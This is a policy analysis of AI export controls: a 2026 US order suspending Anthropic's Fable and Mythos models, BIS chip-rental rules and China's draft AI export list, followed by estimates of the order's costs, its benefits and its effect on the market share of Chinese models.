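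Politics seems to have determined when the rule came out, but the danger was much older. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and the House passed its bill on remote access ten months before the rule. In May 2025, BIS warned that renting chips to train models for Chinese companies could be a sign of military use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The rule runs to 132 pages, so officials had very likely started work on it before Huang resigned.

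Some details are harder to defend. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) explains that advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, unless they are for companies headquartered in the United States that meet reporting requirements. BIS can investigate an American company more easily than a Malaysian one, which is a fair security reason for the exception. The exception also gives American cloud companies an advantage in five growing markets.

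BIS also says its 2023 rules already banned renting these chips to Chinese companies. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this claim, because companies had widely understood the practice to be legal. Either BIS left a serious violation largely alone for three years, or it is blaming companies for following the rules as they then stood. The claim is also hard to reconcile with BIS's lobbying for a law to give it power over remote access.

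### China's controls

China also gives security reasons for controls that serve other purposes. In August 2020, when the first Trump administration was forcing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China's Commerce Ministry added technology for personalised recommendations to its list of restricted exports. The ministry said it wanted to "safeguard national economic security", according to Taipei Times' *China to curb some AI tech exports* (2020). A Chinese trade professor promptly told state news agency Xinhua that ByteDance should consider halting its negotiations. The timing suggests that Beijing mainly wanted a say in the sale, although there is a security argument for controlling software that can influence what millions of people see.

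The Chinese government applied similar pressure to Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. Manus had moved from Beijing to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025 for more than $2 billion. In March 2026 the authorities summoned Manus's chief executive and chief scientist and barred them from leaving China, according to the Korean report *중국, AI 모델·에이전트 기술 수출 제한한다* from OhmyNews. It says Chinese leaders compared the deal to carelessly selling off seedlings. That comparison reflects a concern about economic growth more than about weapons. The deal collapsed after a security review, ChinaTalk reports.

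On 16 October the Chinese government proposed a general rule. Its draft lists 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, and would require a licence to export the core technology of a large model if the model meets any of three conditions:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

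ChinaTalk found that no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October and only four had reached the second. The third is so vague that officials could apply it to almost any successful model. Companies had to register exports of the listed technologies immediately, even though the list was still a draft. The registration requirement also covers deals that put a foreign company in control of Chinese technology, so it would apply to future sales like that of Manus.

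The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports a ministry spokesperson's statement that the government wanted to stop non-state actors and others from misusing AI to attack critical infrastructure. The draft's details do not fit this aim very well. Foreign customers could still use the models online, and OhmyNews reports that companies releasing a new open model would get automatic permission. The draft also restricts 12 solar technologies, which would be of little use in such attacks. The listed industries are all ones in which Chinese companies have become very competitive.

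CNews' *Китай ограничит вывоз технологий* (2026), a Russian report that draws on Reuters, describes China's aim as keeping the technology in the country while earning money from foreign access to it. Chinese leaders may see no contradiction between this commercial aim and a security one. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping said that protecting intellectual property is part of national security. If a government defines security this broadly, almost any commercial control can count as a security measure, so outsiders can learn very little about its motives from the reason it gives.

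The draft is nevertheless more open than Lutnick's June letter, since companies could read it and had a month to comment. Its restrictions are also nearly the opposite. China would let foreigners use its models but control who gets a copy, whereas the June order stopped foreigners from using models whose weights had never left Anthropic's control.

| Case | Like cases alike? | Fits the stated harm? | Changes with evidence? | Reasons published? | Who gains? |
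|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, 2026 | No, by the government's own concession about the technology | Disputed; two courts disagree | Little sign of it | Mostly after Anthropic sued | Rival suppliers |
| June 2026 order | Partly; GPT-5.6 limited, GPT-5.5 left alone | Poorly | Yes, but concessions came at the same time | No | Rivals briefly; the government, through Anthropic's commitments |
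| Controls on uncooperative laboratories, as Michael described them | Unknown | Only if refusing leaves a danger in place | Unknown | No | The government |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Developers yes; countries less so | Fairly well for theft | Designed to, but never enforced | Yes | Companies based in the US and 18 allies |
| H200 sales to China | No, compared with the June order | Only if dependence on US chips slows China | Unknown | Unknown | Nvidia and Chinese buyers |
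| November 2026 rule | Mostly; US companies get an exception | Well, if the aim is a technical lead | Unknown; too recent | Yes | US cloud companies |
| China's algorithm controls, 2020 | Unknown | Doubtful | Unknown | Only in general terms | Beijing, in the TikTok dispute |
| Manus, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | China's AI industry |
| China's October 2026 draft | Unknown; the top-ten condition leaves much to officials | Poorly for misuse, better for protecting technology | Unknown until the final version | Yes | Chinese companies selling online access |

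## Measuring what a control costs and achieves

The motive for a control doesn't determine whether it does more good than harm. Measuring that requires comparing what happened under the control with what would have happened without it. The costs are easier to see than the benefits, because users complain when a service stops, while a prevented attack leaves no victims or damaged networks to count.

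### Judging a control after the fact

Suppose criminals would have used Fable 5 for one serious attack a year on average, at random times. Even without a control, the chance of no attack in eighteen days would be

exp(−18/365) ≈ 95 per cent.

If attacks happened once a month on average, the chance of seeing none in eighteen days would be about 55 per cent. Eighteen days without an attack are therefore very weak evidence either that a control worked or that there was nothing to prevent.

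Anthropic could check its logs to see whether anyone besides Amazon's researchers used the reported technique between 9 and 12 June, and how far they got. If several accounts had used it to look for flaws in other people's systems, the order probably interrupted that search. But Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, so the ordinary records from those first days would have expired by 12 July unless somebody saved them. An official who imposes a control should ask the provider on the first day to preserve its logs.

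Officials can also calculate how much a control would have to reduce the risk of an attack to justify its cost. Suppose one million people relied on Fable for work, and losing it cost each of them $5 per working day. Over the 12 weekdays between the order and its withdrawal, the total would be $60 million. If the feared attack would have caused $1 billion of damage, the control was worthwhile only if it made that attack at least 6 percentage points less likely. The dollar amounts and the number of users are invented, but Anthropic could supply real cost figures, and officials would then have to say whether they believed the control reduced the risk by the required amount.

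### What users and businesses lost

No customer could use Fable from the night of 12 June until 1 July. Anthropic's figure of hundreds of millions is the number of people who had access to the model, and the company does not seem to have published how many used it. Its other models stayed available, so most users lost Fable's advantage over the next best model and had the trouble of switching.

Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few firms can have built much on it. The order would have cost far more a year after launch. Legion LegalTech called its harm existential, but its lawsuit ended before it had to prove any losses, and nobody seems to have published a total for losses across the businesses that used the model.

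An earlier is-informed letter shows how large such a cost can be. In April 2025 BIS sent one requiring licences for exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, according to National Law Review. The public learned of that letter only because Nvidia had to tell its shareholders. Anthropic, a private company in June 2026, had no such duty. Bove notes that it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the risk of the government switching off its models could hinder the sale.

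*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users still complained after Fable returned, citing blocked biology questions, tighter limits on coding and caps on subscribers' use. Only the coding complaints clearly relate to the new classifier and its false alarms. The caps look like a commercial decision, so they should not count as a harm caused by the control.

### What defenders lost

Mythos 5 had fewer users than Fable, but losing it may have mattered more. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* reports that about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries lost access, including energy, water, health and telecoms providers. The countries included France, Germany, Italy, Japan, India, Australia and South Korea. Approved American institutions got the model back after two weeks. National Law Review wrote in the second half of July that Mythos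 was still limited to such institutions, which would mean foreign defenders went without it for more than a month.

For a defender, the loss is mostly delay. If a water company found ten serious flaws with Mythos on 29 June instead of 15 June, each flaw stayed open for 14 extra days. The delay does no harm unless an attacker finds one of the flaws first. The partners could have counted the flaws they found before and after the interruption, but they do not seem to have published such a count. Some partners may have gone back to Mythos Preview, which the order did not cover.

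Two days after the order, the security experts asked the government in an open letter to lift the controls (Ortutay, 2026, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions*). SC Media counted 126 signatures, at least 26 of them from current or former heads of security (*100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*). The signatories, led by Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They also argued that the order took the best tools away from defenders.

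These two claims weaken each other. If GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 can do nearly the same work as Fable, an attacker gains little from Fable, but a defender who loses it can also switch to the other two. The signatories could answer that defenders obey the law while attackers do not, a point Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the security firm Nozomi Networks, made to SC Media. A hospital that loses a model has to approve a replacement and may have to change its contracts, whereas a criminal can open an account under a false name or download an open model the same afternoon. So the order probably did hurt defenders more than attackers, but if the alternatives are as good as the signatories say, the harm to defenders was moderate.

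### Foreign governments and rival suppliers

G7 leaders met in Évian, France, five days after the order. President Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called their reaction "strictly nationalist", according to AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). He warned that American AI companies would lose value if Washington could switch off access at will. He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. AP gave no amount, so it is hard to tell whether France has since spent more than it otherwise would have.

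Clubic reports that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, shared Macron's worry. Several delegations talked to Lutnick about a "trusted partner" status for countries and companies but reached no agreement at the summit. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI, but this also led to no binding result.

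The order increased European distrust, which AP notes was already growing. AP also notes that the European Commission published a package on technological sovereignty the same month. The Commission must have started preparing it well before 12 June.

Rival suppliers reacted faster than governments. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that, in response to the order, Z.ai marketed GLM-5.2 by promising borderless access, Rio de Janeiro's city government released an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana AI advertised Fugu Ultra as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". But training and testing a model of this kind takes longer than a few days, so the order can have influenced only the timing and the advertising.

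Fugu is also less independent than the advertisement suggests. It breaks a request into smaller tasks and passes them to other companies' models, as The Indian Express' *What is Fugu, Sakana’s new AI agent-orchestrator to help navigate export controls?* explains. Sakana has not disclosed which models Fugu chooses. If one provider has to withdraw a model, Fugu can use another, which helps protect it against an order like the one in June. A broader order covering all the leading American models could leave Fugu much weaker.

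By September, Sakana AI was still promising "supply chain resilience" in *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026), although it now put more emphasis on cost. It had also started adding open models from Nvidia, an American company.

Lasting moves by governments are harder to find. The United Arab Emirates' K2 Think and Singapore's SEA-LION both have versions based on Qwen, but those came out in 2025. As of early December, there seems to be no public case of a government dropping an American model because of the June order. Governments have few other suppliers to turn to. National Law Review cites Stanford University's AI Index, which counted 59 notable models from American organisations in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones, and no more than eight from any other country. It adds that more than a third of national projects built on an open model use an American one.

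### Did the order drive users to Chinese models?

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that denying foreign customers access to models pushes them towards Chinese ones, which anyone can download. They cite data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. Chinese open-weight models received under 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of the traffic among its top models in 2026.

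Most of this rise came before the order. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* (2025) gives the early figures from OpenRouter's study, and CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) calculated the share for the four weeks to 14 April. For the last two shares below, the Chinese totals come from two reports by Yicai Global, a Chinese business news service, and are divided by all the tokens OpenRouter handled in the same week.

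| Period | Chinese share of tokens on OpenRouter |
|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 1.2% |
| 2025, average | 13% |
| Mid-March to mid-April 2026 | 52% |
| 7–13 September 2026 | 48% |
| 16–22 November 2026 | 53% |

Even if the 61 per cent figure is accurate, about 85 per cent of the gain since late 2024 (50.8 of 59.8 percentage points) came before mid-April. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that in November, Chinese models led American ones for the 30th week in a row. That run therefore began in the week ending 3 May, almost six weeks before Lutnick's letter.

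The 61 per cent figure also leaves out models below the top of the ranking, which makes a big difference. In the November week, Chinese models among the top nine handled 111.2 trillion tokens and American ones handled 19.2 trillion. The Chinese models' share was 85 per cent of the top nine's tokens, but only 53 per cent of the 210 trillion on the whole platform. The 53 per cent is probably a little low, since it leaves out smaller Chinese models. Comparing a share of the top models' tokens with an earlier share of all tokens would show a rise that did not happen.

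AI Central's *The Undercut* argues the opposite, that American firms' use of Chinese models "surged during the blackout". It reports that daily use of GLM-5.2 grew 27-fold in the model's first week on Vercel, another platform for developers. But a new model starts with almost no use, so a huge multiple is normal. GLM-5.2 also came out within days of the order, which makes it very hard to separate the order's effect from that of the release.

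OpenRouter's total traffic shows no sign of a surge in the first few days after the order. It rose from 44.6 trillion tokens to 47.1 trillion in the week ending 15 June, according to NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To MiniMax*. This 5.6 per cent rise was smaller than the average weekly growth of roughly 8 per cent over the following three months. But the total combines Chinese and American models, and only the last three days of that week came after the order.

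Price explains much of the shift. Fortune (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash costs $0.14 per million input tokens, while the American model GPT-5.5 costs $5.00, about 36 times as much. The start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive said this saved millions, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that companies were already switching to cheaper models when Kimi K3 came out in July.

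Chinese models are so cheap that their share of tokens overstates their share of spending. CodeSOTA estimated from each developer's average prices that Chinese developers received about 22 per cent of spending in the four weeks to mid-April, with 52 per cent of the tokens, while Anthropic received 46 per cent of spending with 12 per cent of the tokens.

OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates its revenue at about $140 million a year. Its users have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch models, so they are probably more sensitive to price than most. Its figures exclude requests that customers send directly to OpenAI or Anthropic, which understates use of American models. They also exclude open models that companies run on their own machines, which probably understates use of Chinese models.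 It is therefore unclear which country's share the figures understate.

The order may still have had some effect. UBS analyst Xiong Wei said foreign companies' adoption of Chinese models accelerated from May to June, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The order came in the middle of that period, but he attributed the acceleration to cost. Large companies and governments can also take a year or more to change suppliers, so their decisions might not appear in any figures from 2026.

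A better test would compare foreign customers with American ones. Both lost Fable in June, but the foreign ones had more reason to fear a repeat. If the Chinese share rose by 8 points among foreign customers after the order and by 5 points among American ones, the extra 3 points would be a rough estimate of the effect of that fear. OpenRouter could make this comparison if it knows where its customers are. The published figures above don't include it.

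Any customers who did leave because of the order also took their requests away from Anthropic's monitoring.

### What the control may have achieved

Anthropic blocked Amazon's jailbreak technique within eighteen days of the order, and the order was probably part of the reason. The company considered the jailbreak minor and might otherwise have fixed it later or not at all. But if Anthropic was right, the fix prevented very little harm. If the jailbreak had been serious, Anthropic would have had its own reasons to fix it, and an export control would have been necessary only if the company had refused.

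The order may have led to better ways of reporting flaws. On 30 June, Anthropic announced a programme for outside researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable, and a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. This makes it easier for researchers to tell the company about a flaw before the White House learns of it. Any developer can set up such a programme voluntarily, without an export control, though the events of June may have made it seem more urgent.

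Closer testing was also largely possible without an export control. Anthropic says it had worked with government testers for nearly two years before the order, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to testing in May without one. The order probably led Anthropic to promise more, particularly computing power for government research.

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6 is the best evidence that the government can delay a model by asking. AI Central says about 20 organisations had the model for 13 days before its public launch on 9 July. But OpenAI agreed two weeks after the order against Anthropic, so it may have feared the same treatment. A credible threat can make requests more effective, although a law that let a judge stop a release would also create such a threat.

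The order was also a warning to other laboratories, but a warning works best if they know what to avoid, and Lutnick did not publish the evidence or a standard. A competitor could respond by fixing reported flaws quickly, which would make its models safer. It could also decide to stay on good terms with officials and discourage outsiders from looking for flaws, neither of which would make its models safer.

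Keeping the models from foreign military-intelligence users, which Lutnick cited in his letter, is the benefit that would most clearly have required compulsion. Any such users with accounts lost access to Fable for eighteen days, but it is not public whether there were any. The effect would have been the same if Anthropic had agreed to a request to pause the model, but both sides say it did not.

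### What the record of chip controls can tell us

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, so chip controls have a longer record to examine than controls on AI models. Graylin and Rosenwasser think the chip controls failed, while the opposite view is that they slowed China.

A narrowing gap does not show whether the controls worked, because that depends on how large the gap would have been without them. If Chinese models went from twelve months behind to six, but would have been only two months behind without the controls, then the controls set them back four months. If they would have been six months behind anyway, the controls achieved nothing.

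The better evidence that the controls slowed China concerns chips rather than models. Huawei's small chip output, which Feith described to the Senate, makes it plausible that Chinese developers have less computing power than they want, but it does not show how many months this has delayed them. The nine-month lag that Tom's Hardware reported as possible in November is only a forecast.

The controls also changed too often to count as a single experiment. According to National Law Review, the government restricted the H20 in April 2025, let sales resume in July, and in January 2026 began considering exports of the more powerful H200 case by case. Throughout this period, Chinese companies could rent advanced chips abroad. Their progress is therefore good evidence against controls with gaps like these, but much weaker evidence against a strict control.

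Supporters of chip controls could always make that excuse, since no control is perfect. They should say in advance what result would change their minds, and they could start with the November 2026 rule on renting chips. If BIS enforces the rule and it works as intended, Chinese developers' large new models should fall further behind during 2027 than the four to eight months that testers measured in 2026. If the lag stays the same or shrinks, supporters will have to explain what else could have caused that.

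Even if chip controls clearly succeeded, that would be weak support for controlling access to models. A country that cannot buy advanced chips needs years to build factories to make them, and the shortage affects every model it trains in the meantime. Someone who loses access to Fable can switch to another model the same day, and to keep them behind, a government would have to impose the costs of June again with each new model.
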